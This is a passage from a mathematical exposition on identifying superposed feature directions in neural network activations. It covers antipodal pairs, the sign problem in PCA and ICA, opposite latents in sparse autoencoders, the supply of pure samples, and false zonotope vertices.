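This mistake is less likely for shapes with more features per dimension. Mondal and colleagues prove that a set of directions still surrounds the origin after any s of them are removed exactly when every direction in the space has a positive dot product with at least s + 1 directions in the original set. By this test, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a set of pairs can't lose any direction and still surround the origin, while a pentagon can lose any one and the antiprism any two.

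Someone who has W can run the same program on its columns and compare the result with that from the activations. If the two disagree, usually the sample is too small or someone has shifted the data. The columns can also be graded by their cosine measure, which optimisation researchers use to judge sets of search directions. It is the cosine of the largest angle between any direction in the space and its nearest column, and it is positive only if the columns surround the origin. A triangle has a cosine measure of 0.5, two perpendicular pairs 0.71 and a pentagon 0.81.

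*A deterministic algorithm to compute the cosine measure* (2020) computes the exact cosine measure from the bases contained in the set of directions. A set of m antipodal pairs contains 2^m bases, or about a million in 20 dimensions. *On the computation of the cosine measure in high dimensions* (2025) reports that perpendicular pairs have the highest cosine measure, 1/√m, among minimal sets of 2m directions. This maximum is only 0.18 in 30 dimensions, so a low cosine measure in a large model does not by itself show that a fault in training left the directions nearly on one side of the origin.

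## Second check: opposite pairs and the sign problem

An antipodal pair spans a line, and a line has no edges, so vertex finding on the cone fails for every pair. Pairs also cause trouble for methods that do not look for edges at all. If features 1 and 2 have the directions w and −w, together they add

x_1 w + x_2 (−w) = (x_1 − x_2) w

to the activation. The activation depends on the two features only through the difference s = x_1 − x_2, a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when feature 1 is active alone and negative when feature 2 is active alone. A method that writes activations as linear combinations of sources, and lets the sources take either sign, needs only one source for the two features.

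A method that recovers directions only up to sign cannot distinguish a model with 2m features in m mutually perpendicular opposite pairs from a model with m signed sources in m dimensions and no superposition. Someone who has W can identify the pairs from cosines close to −1, but someone who has only the activations must first find the lines and then decide whether each contains one signed source or two opposite features.

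### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for perpendicular unit vectors u that maximise the variance of u · h. Replacing u with −u reverses the sign of every u · h but leaves the variance unchanged. Each component is therefore an axis, and the software picks one of its two ends arbitrarily. Once PCA has returned w, it cannot return −w as a later component, because −w is not perpendicular to w. (Any algorithm that finds a direction and then projects it out of the data loses the opposite feature in the same way.)

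PCA can also miss the axis. If the features are independent and have the same variance v, the covariance matrix of the activations is v WWᵀ. In the triangular bipyramid, the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ is along the pair's axis, so the first component is that axis. For three perpendicular pairs, all three eigenvalues are equal, so PCA returns three arbitrary perpendicular axes. It finds the correct ones only if the pairs have different variances, for example because their features are active at different rates.

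### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) models the observations as h = As, where A is an unknown matrix and the entries of s are unknown, statistically independent sources. In a standard example, several people talk in a room, and each of several microphones records a different mixture of their voices. ICA fits a linear transformation of h to make the outputs as independent as possible.

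The natural quantity to minimise is the mutual information of the outputs, which is zero exactly when they are independent. But mutual information is extremely hard to estimate, as Eriksson (2004) points out in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, so some algorithms use simpler statistics. JADE, for example, uses fourth-order cumulants. The simplest of these, excess kurtosis, is enough to show how ICA treats a pair.

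Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and positive for a variable that is usually zero and occasionally large. For a pair of features with p = 0.1, the excess kurtosis of s is about 6.6. Suppose that a model consists of m such pairs, all perpendicular and of unit length, and let a_k be the cosine between u and the axis of pair k. The excess kurtosis of u · h is then

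6.6 (a_1⁴ + a_2⁴ + … + a_m⁴).

The squares of the a_k add up to 1, so the sum of fourth powers is largest when u lies along an axis. Halfway between two axes, the variance is the same as on the axes, but the excess kurtosis is only 3.3. ICA can therefore find the axes of equal pairs where PCA cannot. However, a_k and −a_k have the same fourth power, so ICA does not separate the two ends of an axis, and the two features in a pair still share one component.

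The sign is undetermined whichever statistic is used. *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) gives a simpler proof of a result by Comon that ICA relies on. Under mild assumptions, if a vector has independent entries and a linear transformation of it does too, the transformation can only reorder and rescale the entries. The scaling factors may be negative, so independence alone does not fix the sign.

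When a feature has its own dimension, the sign of its direction is easy to fix afterwards, because the feature's values lie on one side of zero and the direction should point that way. An opposite pair shares one dimension, with a feature at each end.

### More features than dimensions

Comon's conditions require at least as many observed coordinates as sources, which rules out superposition unless the extra features are hidden in pairs. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, extend them to a wider class of models. As Eriksson's thesis states the theorem, the distribution of the observations determines the columns of A, up to their order, length and sign, if either

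- no source has a normal distribution, or
- the columns are linearly independent and at most one source has a normal distribution.

The theorem only considers descriptions of the data in which no two columns are collinear, meaning that no column is a multiple of another.

Most of the shapes meet these conditions. Feature values between 0 and 1 are never normally distributed, and no two directions in a triangle, tetrahedron, pentagon or antiprism are collinear. If the features are independent, the distribution of the activations determines these directions up to sign, even though they surround the origin. The rotated triangles of the previous section fit every activation, but the feature values they require are not independent.

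The reversed triangle has feature values 1 − x_i, which are also independent, so the theorem does not rule it out. Sparsity distinguishes it from the original, because x_i is usually zero and 1 − x_i is usually one. The theorem does not provide an algorithm, and ordinary ICA with a square matrix returns at most m components, which is too few for any of these shapes.

An opposite pair, w and −w, violates the condition on collinear columns because each vector is −1 times the other. Eriksson shows that two collinear columns can always be replaced by one, whose source is a weighted sum of the two original sources. For an opposite pair, this merged source is x_1 − x_2, up to sign. In a triangular bipyramid, for example, the theorem identifies four lines for the five features.

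Allowing collinear columns would leave the number of sources undefined. If a source has the same distribution as a sum of independent parts, each part could count as a separate source along the same line. For some distributions, including the Poisson and gamma, this splitting can go on indefinitely.

The same condition appears when the observer can do more than watch. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers a function of the form

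f(x) = σ_1(v_1 · x) + … + σ_n(v_n · x),

which the observer can evaluate at any chosen input x. Here the v_i are unit vectors, and each σ_i is an unknown response to one of them. Liu's algorithm finds every direction whose response is clearly non-linear, up to sign, even when there are more directions than dimensions. It requires the sine of the angle between any two directions to be at least some positive number γ. The sine is zero for opposite directions, and the responses to v and −v add up to a single function of v · x. The guaranteed running time is polynomial in 1/γ, so directions that are almost opposite satisfy the assumption but may be expensive to separate.

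### Splitting the component at zero

The simplest repair uses the fact that feature values are never negative. Let u be the unit vector along the recovered axis. The observer replaces the single component u · h with two:

- max(u · h, 0), with direction u
- max(−u · h, 0), with direction −u

The toy model's ReLU separates the pair in the same way. Without the split, a non-negative readout along u would respond to only one member of the pair.

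Splitting recovers both directions exactly, because the pair's contribution stays on the line whether one feature or both are active. It can also recover their lengths. The value of s reaches 1 only when feature 1 is at full strength and feature 2 is off, so with enough samples the farthest points on the two sides approach w and −w.

The feature values, like the toy model's own outputs, are wrong when both features are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. For uniformly distributed values, the larger of two active values averages 2/3 but comes out as 1/3 on average, and the smaller always comes out as zero. No decoder can correct this exactly, because many pairs of values have the same difference.

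Two on-off features in an opposite pair cancel completely when both are active, so that input is indistinguishable from one with neither active. Shi and colleagues calculate that the split then recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, compared with about 0.95 for uniformly distributed values.

These errors are rare for a single pair but more common in a model with many pairs. With 30 independent pairs, at least one pair has both features active on 26 percent of inputs at p = 0.1, and on 0.3 percent at p = 0.01.

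Each component has to be split at its value for the empty input. ICA software usually centres the data, and then this value is no longer zero. If a feature with its own dimension has p = 0.1, centring shifts its value to −0.05 on the 90 percent of inputs where it is off. Splitting at zero would then create a second feature that is active on more than 90 percent of inputs. The empty input's value appears as a tall spike in a histogram of the component, and a component with values on only one side of the spike should not be split.

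### One signed variable or two features?

Values on both sides of the spike could come from two features or from a single variable that takes both signs, such as how positive or negative the tone of a sentence is. The histogram along the line may not distinguish the two cases.

For two independent features with the same p and uniform values, s is exactly zero when both are off, which has probability (1 − p)². Inputs with one active feature add a constant density of p(1 − p) on each side. Inputs with both active add p²(1 − |s|), because small differences are more common than large ones. The total density away from the spike is therefore

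p − p²|s|.

At p = 0.1, the density falls from 0.1 near the centre to 0.09 at the ends. It would be flat if the two features were never active together. This slope is hard to measure in sparse data. At p = 0.1, the average size of the non-zero values is 0.491, compared with 0.5 for a flat density. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 4,300 non-zero values, or 23,000 inputs. At p = 0.01, it takes about 24 million inputs. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the feature values are uniform, which is unlikely outside a toy model.

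Even a perfect histogram of s would not show what produced it. Suppose that s is 1 on 9 percent of inputs, −1 on 9 percent, and 0 on the other 82 percent. Exactly this distribution could come from two independent on-off features with p = 0.1, from two features that are each active on 9 percent of inputs but never together, or from one signed variable with three values.

More generally, the activation depends on x_1 and x_2 only through their difference, so a single variable equal to that difference would produce the same activations. Therefore, no statistic computed from the activations, even one that accounts for correlations with other features, can rule out the single variable.

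The histogram can sometimes provide evidence against two features. If two independent on-off features are each on with probability p, their difference is non-zero with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. A variable that equals 1 on 30 percent of inputs and −1 on another 30 percent is non-zero on 60 percent, so it cannot be the difference between two such features. A histogram with no spike at zero is also evidence against two sparse features, because both would often be off together.

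Evidence from the inputs is needed to conclude that a line holds two features. If one end responds to French text and the other to chess problems, it is hard to see a single property behind both. The observer can then construct inputs with both properties, such as a chess problem in French. If the two responses roughly cancel, as x_1 − x_2 predicts, the case for two features is much stronger, because opposite values of a single property, such as hot and cold, would not normally occur together at full strength.

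### Opposite latents in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually have non-negative latents, so they need two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such pairs appear in SAEs trained on language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Earlier work had found many latents active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and researchers disagreed over whether they were training artefacts.

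Each SAE latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions. Each latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. A score near 1 can come from two nearly identical latents or two nearly opposite ones, but they checked the signs and found that high scores came from opposite pairs. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30 percent of tokens. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, in other layers of Gemma, and in two types of SAE.

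To test whether training caused the dense latents, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace they span from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, but removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, but it does not show whether each pair stands for one variable or two.

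Dorrell reports that the opposite pairs disappear with the AbsoluteTopK activation function, which allows negative latents. The reduction to x_1 − x_2 predicts this, since one signed latent is enough for a line. It predicts the same result for two features that share the line, so we can't use the disappearance to choose between the two explanations.

Dorrell also proves how many latents are optimal when the data lie on a line. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the latents, all decoder directions have length 1, and the SAE can choose a bias b. If the penalty is very small, the reconstruction is almost perfect, and the remaining loss is proportional to the average distance between the data and b, which is smallest when b is the median. If more than half of the data share the smallest value, or more than half share the largest, the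 median is that value, all other data lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and the optimum uses two latents with opposite directions.

A third latent never improves on this solution, even if some of the data form a separate cluster of very large values. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two became active.

In this theorem, a variable is sparse if it often takes its smallest value, which is negative for a signed variable. For an antipodal pair with p = 0.01, the difference s is zero on 98 percent of inputs, but its smallest value is −1. Its median is zero, so the best SAE has a bias at zero and two opposite latents, one for positive values of s and one for negative values. An SAE with a small penalty therefore splits the component at zero on its own and finds both feature directions. It does the same for a single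 signed variable with the same distribution.

Dorrell extends the argument to higher dimensions, where the number of latents depends on how many rays from the bias are needed to reach all the data. A dictionary with 30 latents trained on cross-shaped data used only four, one for each arm. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs produce such a cross if only one feature is active at a time. When features from both pairs are active together, the data also fill the space between the arms, and a large enough dictionary can lower its penalty by adding latents for the sums of those features.

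The result for a line also explains why no dense latent in Gemma is active on more than half of the tokens, since at most half of the data can lie on each side of the median. The explanation is approximate because Sun and colleagues used SAEs with sparsity rules that differ from the penalty in the theorem.

Activation frequencies give only a rough indication of which kind of pair an SAE has found. If two independent features are each active with probability p, each latent is active on a fraction p − p²/2 of inputs, because each feature determines the sign in only half of the cases where both are active. In the toy model, two equally important features share a dimension up to p = 4/7, where each latent is active on 41 percent of inputs. Latents that are active on 10 to 40 percent of tokens could therefore come from a pair of fairly frequent features. If two opposite latents together cover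 nearly all tokens, a single signed variable is more likely, because the value is then rarely zero.

Sun and colleagues also found that the combined activation of one pair near the end of the model closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Removing the direction of one latent in this pair lowers the entropy, so it seems natural to read the pair as a single signed variable.

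Other pairs do not fit either explanation well. One pair in layer 12 switches between "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent and asked another language model to judge which latent's examples the output resembled. The judge found 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 percent when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that the line tracks whichever topic is current, in which case its two ends have no fixed meaning.

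They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own variables. In that case, even the line through an opposite pair may not be a feature direction.

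## Third check: does sparsity supply enough pure samples?

The first two checks depend on where the feature directions lie, and the third depends on the data. Vertex finding assumes separability, so every feature must be active alone in at least one sample. If the features are independent and equally frequent, n and p determine how often a feature is active alone.

A given feature is active with probability p, and the other n − 1 features are all off with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Any of the n features can be the lone one, so the share of pure samples is

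np(1 − p)^(n−1).

Empty inputs give no information about directions, so the share of pure samples among non-zero samples is also useful. It equals the share among all samples divided by 1 − (1 − p)^n. In both formulas, n counts only the features the model has stored. A dropped feature hardly changes the activation, so a sample is still almost pure if one stored feature and several dropped ones are active.

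| Stored features n | p | Average number active, np | Pure share of all samples | Pure share of non-zero samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20% | 90% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 27% | 81% |

The share of pure samples depends on the average number of active features, np. A p of 0.05 therefore gives plenty of pure samples with five features but far too few with 400. For large n, the pure share of non-zero samples is close to np/(e^(np) − 1), which is 58 percent when one feature is active on average and 31 percent when two are.

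The share of all samples that are pure peaks at p = 1/n, where it is about 37 percent for large n. Making features sparser than this mostly adds empty inputs. The pure share of the non-zero samples keeps rising, but the observer has to collect more data to get the same number of non-zero samples.

### Pure samples near full strength

Without noise, a pure sample of any size has exactly the right direction. Its size matters when the feature directions surround the origin, because the observer then has to look for corners of the bounded hull, and each feature's corner lies at its full value of 1. In a pentagon, a pure sample with a value below 0.31 is not a corner, even if no two features are ever active together, because it lies closer to the origin than the line joining the two neighbouring features at full strength.

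Suppose that the observer wants a sample near the vertex, with the feature alone and above 0.9. Only a tenth of the pure samples are that strong. With five features and p = 0.05, the probability for a given feature is

0.05 × 0.95⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250 samples. Call this probability q. A sample of ln(20n)/q inputs is enough to leave at most a 5 percent chance that any feature lacks such a sample. That is about 1,100 inputs for the five features, 29,000 for the 60 features, and 134,000 for the 400 features at p = 0.001. For 400 features at p = 0.05 it is 1.4 trillion.

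### Purity within a block

Orthogonal blocks seem to offer a solution to the shortage of pure samples. In a model with 30 antipodal pairs and p = 0.05, a given feature is active without its partner on 4.75 percent of inputs. It is active without any of the other 59 features on only 0.24 percent, about 20 times less often.

The first figure applies to the network, because its readout of a feature is unaffected by anything outside that feature's block. An observer, however, sees the sum of all the blocks. To use samples that are pure within one block, the observer has to project the activations onto that block's subspace, which requires already knowing the subspace.

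Principal component analysis sometimes reveals how the features split into orthogonal subspaces, as in the triangular bipyramid, but not when there are 30 equal pairs. Independent component analysis can find those pairs, but it doesn't need pure samples.

The half-space test from the first check also helps when some features have a dimension to themselves. Take the model with 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. By the earlier calculation, at p = 0.2 it stores eight features. The two most important each have their own dimension, and the other six form three pairs that each share one. Feature 1 is the only active stored feature on 4 percent of inputs. But the observer can use the test to find the space that the pairs span and project it out. A pure sample of feature 1 then only requires feature 1 to be active and feature 2 to be off, which happens on 16 percent of inputs.

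### Rare features

When frequencies differ, feature i is active alone with probability p_i times the product of (1 − p_j) over the other features. Lowering p_i therefore reduces the number of pure samples for feature i, but not the fraction of its samples that are pure.

The model drops some rare features, as it did with the fifth feature of the stretched pentagon, so these are no problem for the observer. But a feature stored opposite a common one remains worth storing however rare it is, so a feature active on one input in 100,000 could have a full-length column. If 59 other features are each active with p = 0.05, the observer would need about two million inputs to see it alone once.

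### Noise

Larger samples also tolerate more noise. A sideways error of 0.05 turns a pure sample of value 0.9 by about 3 degrees, and one of value 0.2 by about 14 degrees. Dropped features can cause such errors even in the toy model. If 340 of them have columns of length 0.01 and p = 0.05, together they typically shift an activation by about 0.024.

There are guarantees for noisy data, but they come from problems without superposition. A standard method, the successive projection algorithm, picks the longest data point, projects its direction out of all the data and repeats. To find r directions, it tolerates noise up to the order of

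σ_min(W) / (√r κ(W)²),

according to the bound in Gillis's survey. Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of W, which measures how close its columns are to being linearly dependent, and κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. With more directions than dimensions, the columns are dependent and σ_min is zero, so the guarantee permits no noise at all. Even for independent directions, *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes the bounds as "relatively weak", because the noise has to be rather small.

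*Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (Gillis, 2013) proposes a variant that uses the non-negativity of the weights when it projects. Gillis proves that it is more robust to noise and works for a broader class of non-negative matrices. It still assumes pure samples, so it doesn't help with the case in the third row of the table.

### What extreme sparsity guarantees

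Pure samples are also central to the best-known guarantee for sparse autoencoders in this setting, although sparse autoencoders do not search for vertices. Cui and colleagues analyse an autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode, with at least n latents, no bias and no sparsity penalty. They prove that the true feature directions minimise its reconstruction loss as S approaches 1, if no two directions have a positive dot product.

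The proof keeps only the inputs with one active feature, since these dominate the loss in the limit. Suppose feature i has value x and its direction w_i has length 1. The latent for feature i then equals x. The ReLU sets the other latents to zero because their directions have zero or negative dot products with w_i. The autoencoder therefore outputs x w_i, which is the activation it received.

Pairs, triangles and tetrahedra meet the condition on dot products, but pentagons and antiprisms do not. In a pentagon with unit lengths, even a pure sample gives the latents of the two neighbours a value of 0.309x each, which makes the reconstruction 19 percent too long. Cui and colleagues note that other activation functions can handle positive dot products. For example, JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A threshold just above 0.31 removes both false values, but it also removes any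 true values below the threshold.

A further theorem is meant to show that the solution is unique when the autoencoder has exactly n latents. This fails for the most common arrangement in toy models. Suppose the features form two perpendicular antipodal pairs in the plane, and the autoencoder's four latents form the same cross rotated by 45 degrees. Each pair of opposite latents reproduces the activation's component along its line, so the four latents together reconstruct every activation exactly, at any sparsity. The loss is therefore zero for the true cross and every rotation of it. Cui and colleagues work through the case of two perpendicular features in two dimensions, where the solution is unique, then extend the claim to all weight matrices without a separate argument.

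A sparsity penalty breaks the tie in favor of the true cross. On a pure sample with value 1, the latents add up to 1 for the true cross and 1.41 for the cross turned by 45 degrees. So pure samples do identify the directions here, but only if the autoencoder's loss penalizes the size of its latents.

At lower sparsity, the latents can be wrong even if the directions are right. In one example from Cui and colleagues, feature 1 has its own dimension, features 2 and 3 form an opposite pair, and the feature values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The latents come out as (0.5, 0.2, 0), so feature 1 has the largest latent even though feature 2 is the strongest feature. The triangle example from the first check is worse, since two of its three active features vanish. Both errors require several features to be active at once, so neither can occur on a pure sample.

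To test the role of sparsity, Cui and colleagues trained autoencoders with 200 latents on activations from a toy model with 200 features and 20 dimensions. The average number of true features that activated the same latent fell as the features became sparser. This trend agrees with the theorem but does not test it, because at most 40 directions fit into 20 dimensions without positive overlap. Getting close to the limit also requires very high sparsity. If the model stored all 200 features, only 31 percent of non-zero samples would be pure at S = 0.99, compared with 90 percent at S = 0.999.

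### At most two active features on average

Dorrell derives a condition that applies at finite sparsity. It concerns an idealised form of dictionary learning, with the same loss as in the earlier result on opposite latents. If a solution is a local optimum, no small change to it lowers this loss. In particular, mixing a little of the other latents into latent k must not lower it. Dorrell turns this requirement into a geometric test on the samples where latent k is off, and shows that data with a pure sample for every feature, plus at least one empty input, pass if

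Σ_{j≠k} (1 − cos θ_kj) E[z_j] / a_j ≤ 1 for every k.

Here θ_kj is the angle between directions k and j, E[z_j] is the average value of latent j over all samples, and a_j is its value on the pure sample.

To pass the test, the cosines with their signs reversed must form a mixture of suitably rescaled samples. Dorrell puts a weight of (1 − cos θ_kj) E[z_j]/a_j on the pure sample of each feature j and the remaining weight on the empty input. The mixture then has the right coordinates, and the inequality ensures that the weight left for the empty input is not negative. (Dorrell discloses that AI wrote the mathematics in this appendix, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.)

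For the toy model the condition becomes very simple. If the directions have length 1 and add up to zero, the cosines between direction k and the other n − 1 directions add up to −1, so the factors (1 − cos θ_kj) add up to n. With values uniform between 0 and 1, each latent averages p/2, and in a large data set the strongest pure sample approaches 1. The condition is then np/2 ≤ 1, or

np ≤ 2.

To pass this check, the average number of features active at a time, np, must be at most 2. The five-feature case passes easily, and so does the 400-feature case at p = 0.001. The 60-feature case passes only up to p = 0.033. The limit also depends on how strong the pure samples are, and falls to np ≤ 1 if the strongest one for each feature has a value of 0.5.

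An autoencoder may not find the features even if this check passes. The underlying test is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum, so other small changes might still lower the loss. Even a local optimum could be worse than another solution, or training might never reach it. Dorrell also warns that the results describe ideal dictionary learning, without the restrictions that a particular encoder adds. If the inequality fails, the solution may still be stable, because samples with several active features can also help satisfy the test.

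### Recovery without any pure samples

Pure samples are not always necessary. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, trained autoencoders on synthetic data in which every sample had exactly three active features. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, they recovered most of them as long as no two features occurred together too often. For each pair, the measure of co-occurrence is the share of one feature's samples in which the other is also active. Recovery fell sharply as the largest of these shares approached 1/√n, which is 0.0625 for 256 features.

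With independent features, this share is about p. For 400 features, 1/√n is 0.05, so the third case in the table is at the point where recovery should break down.

The toy model shows how impure samples can still carry the direction. If the feature directions add up to zero, then averaging all the activations in which feature i is active gives

½ w_i + (p/2) Σ_{j≠i} w_j = ½ (1 − p) w_i.

The other active features cancel out, so the average points exactly along w_i no matter how many of them there are. The observer can't compute this average directly because they don't know which samples contain feature i. But the cancellation explains why averaging over many samples can succeed when searching for extreme points fails.

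Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove two results of this kind. The first shows that the data determine the directions, up to small errors and the splitting of one feature into several. The second shows that a simplified training procedure finds them. Both require at least as many samples as features, a bounded number of active features per sample, and nearly perpendicular directions. The second also assumes that the directions are random. The small polytopes violate the condition on angles. The diffuse arrangement that Bal found with 160 features in 20 dimensions comes closer to meeting this condition, although its typical cosine of 0.21 is still larger than the 0.14 of random directions in 48 dimensions.

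Rare and weak features are harder for this method too. In a test with 384 features in 100 dimensions, Chen, Sheen and colleagues made half the features rarer than the rest. Their basic algorithm, which adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent activates at a set frequency, recovered far fewer features once the rare half occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common half. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target frequency, found a good portion of the rare features even when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often as the common ones. Grouping did not clearly help when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

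### The sparsity that supplies pure samples also packs the directions

In Elhage and colleagues' model with five features in two dimensions, the cone has two edges on dense data, but no sample is pure if every feature is always active. At 80 percent sparsity, the model stores four features in opposite pairs, and 69 percent of the non-zero samples are pure, counting only those four features. At 90 percent sparsity, it stores all five features as a pentagon, and 80 percent are pure. In both arrangements, however, the cone is the whole plane, which has no edges.

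Two sparse features are rarely active together, so sharing a dimension adds little to the network's loss. For the same reason, an active feature is often active alone. Greater sparsity therefore gives the observer more samples on the feature directions, but it also removes the edges that would have marked them.

In two dimensions, dense data can still include nearly pure samples. Among 1,000 dense samples, the one closest to each edge is typically only about a tenth of a degree away, because one of its two values is almost zero. This does not carry over to larger models. With 30 features that are always active, each in its own dimension, the purest of 1,000 samples for a given feature typically still has another feature 89 percent as large.

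Larger models also have a wide range of sparsities where both conditions fail. Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how often both are active at once, so by the earlier calculation equally important features form pairs once p is below 4/7. The share of non-zero samples that are pure depends on all the stored features. In a model with 60 features in 30 dimensions, it exceeds half only when p is below about 0.02. When p is between about 0.02 and 0.57, the directions surround the origin and most non-zero samples are mixtures.

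Below that range, an observer can use the pure samples even if the cone has no edges, because two pure samples of the same feature are exactly parallel, whereas two mixtures with continuous values almost never are. With 400 stored features at p = 0.001, about 17,000 inputs give every feature at least two pure samples with 95 percent probability. A model with at least as many dimensions as features avoids the conflict, since it can give every feature its own dimension at any sparsity and keep the edges of the cone.

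## False vertices made by features that occur together

Vertex finding selects the activations that lie furthest out. These often have several active features rather than one, because the features' directions add up and the sum can lie further out than any single feature. The shape of the model and the way features occur together determine how many of these false vertices appear and whether they hide the features.

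### The shape that all combinations fill

If the feature values can take every combination between 0 and 1, the activations fill a zonotope, the set of all sums x_1 w_1 + … + x_n w_n with each x_i between 0 and 1. Sliding the line segment from 0 to w_1 along the segment from 0 to w_2 gives a parallelogram. Sliding that parallelogram along the segment from 0 to w_3 adds the third feature, and the remaining features are added the same way. *Classification of Vertex-Transitive Zonotopes* (Winter, 2019) lists several equivalent definitions of a zonotope, including the projection of a cube. Here the cube is the set of possible inputs, and W projects it into activation space.

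The cube has 2^n corners, but in a model with superposition, many of them land inside the cube's projection. Each corner that remains a vertex is the sum of all the feature directions on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Only one such set of directions produces each vertex, so anyone who has W can identify the features that make it up. *Sizing the White Whale* (2022) points out that a linear program can check whether a given set of directions adds up to a vertex by searching for a hyperplane that separates the set from the other directions.

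The number of vertices is at most

2 [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, m − 1)],

according to a theorem that Stinson, Gleich and Constantine (2016), in *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices*, quote from earlier work. The zonotope reaches this number when the directions are in general position, which rules out opposite pairs, for example. The formula gives 6 for the triangle, 10 for the pentagon, 14 for the tetrahedron and 58 for the square antiprism. For 160 directions in 20 dimensions, the size of Bal's largest model, it gives about 4 × 10²⁴, so at most one vertex in 10²² could be a feature.

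The table follows from adding up unit directions.

| Arrangement | Vertices | True features among them | Spurious vertices and their distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 4 | 2 | the origin, and the sum at 1.41 |
| Triangle | 6 | 3 | 3 pair sums at 1, each opposite a feature |
| Two perpendicular antipodal pairs | 4 | 0 | 4 pair sums at 1.41, halfway between features |
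| Tetrahedron | 14 | 4 | 6 pair sums at 1.15; 4 sums of three at 1, each opposite a feature |
| Triangular bipyramid | 12 | 0 | 12 sums at 1.41, each a corner of the triangle's hexagon plus a pole |
| Pentagon | 10 | 0 | 5 pair sums opposite the features and 5 sums of three along them, all at 1.62 |
| Square antiprism | 58 | 0 | sums of three to five at 1.90 to 2.31, none along a feature |

With 30 perpendicular pairs, the full hull is a 30-dimensional cube with about a billion corners and 60 faces. Each feature is at the centre of a face, so an observer with enough dense data would do better to look for faces than for corners.

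Sparse data do not fill this cube, but most activations can still lie outside the polytope whose corners are the features. At p = 0.05, about 65 percent of the activations from 30 pairs have feature values that sum to more than 1. All of these lie outside the polytope, except the few in which two opposite features cancel. In 30 dimensions, other samples seldom surround these outlying activations, so many are likely to be vertices of the data's convex hull. The observer may then have thousands of candidates for 60 features.

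### What the hull's own symmetry hides

The triangle's hexagon is unchanged by reflection through the origin, and so is the full hull of any arrangement whose directions add up to zero. The tetrahedron's directions do, so its hull includes the opposites of all four features.

Some hulls have more symmetry than this. Winter calls a polytope vertex-transitive if its symmetries can move any vertex to any other. In the plane, a zonotope has this property if it is a regular polygon, as the triangle's hexagon and the pentagon's decagon are. The shape of either polygon gives no reason to prefer one vertex over another. The tetrahedron's hull is a rhombic dodecahedron, in which four edges meet at each of the six pair sums but only three meet at each of the other eight vertices. An observer could use this difference to discard the pair sums, but would still have to choose between the four features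 and their opposites.

Sharpness can also mislead, since a false vertex can be sharper than a true feature. Stinson and colleagues enumerate the vertices of a zonotope by drawing random vectors u and recording the vertex furthest along each one, which finds sharp vertices often and nearly flat ones rarely. For a zonotope generated by 20 random directions in four dimensions, the method still missed 10 of the 2,320 vertices after ten billion draws. An observer can apply the same procedure to activations by recording the sample furthest along each u. On the full hull of a triangle, it returns a true feature half the time. On the full hull of a tetrahedron, it returns one in only 18 percent of draws, while 65 percent end at a pair sum because those vertices are sharper.

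### How soon pair sums hide a pentagon

In the pentagon arrangement, five of the ten vertices point along features. Each is the sum of a feature and its two neighbours, so its direction is right but its length is 1.62 times too large. But at p = 0.05, exactly three given neighbours are active on only about 1 input in 8,900, and their values are seldom close to 1. Sums of two neighbouring features appear much sooner. These five sums form a pentagon whose sides are 1.31 from the origin, so it encloses all five features even without the sums of three.

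A convex hull does not depend on how often a point occurs, so a single sample can move its boundary. Let feature 1 of the pentagon point to the right, with feature 2 above it and feature 5 below. If features 1 and 2 are active with values a and b, the activation extends a + 0.309b to the right, which is further than w_1 when the sum is more than 1. One such sample above the horizontal axis and another below it, made with features 1 and 5, put w_1 inside the hull, because the line between them crosses the axis beyond w_1. Then no pure sample of feature 1 can be a vertex, however strong it is.

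For values uniform between 0 and 1, a + 0.309b exceeds 1 with probability 0.155. Features 1 and 2 are active and the other three are off with probability

0.05² × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0021.

A suitable sample on a given side therefore appears about once in 3,000 inputs, and it takes about 4,500 inputs on average to get one on each side. By then the data contain about 180 pure samples of feature 1, all hidden by two mixed samples. About 16,000 inputs are enough to hide all five features with 95 percent probability. Both input counts, 4,500 and 16,000, are overestimates, because an especially strong pair on one side can make up for a weaker one on the other, and samples with three active features also help hide the pure samples.

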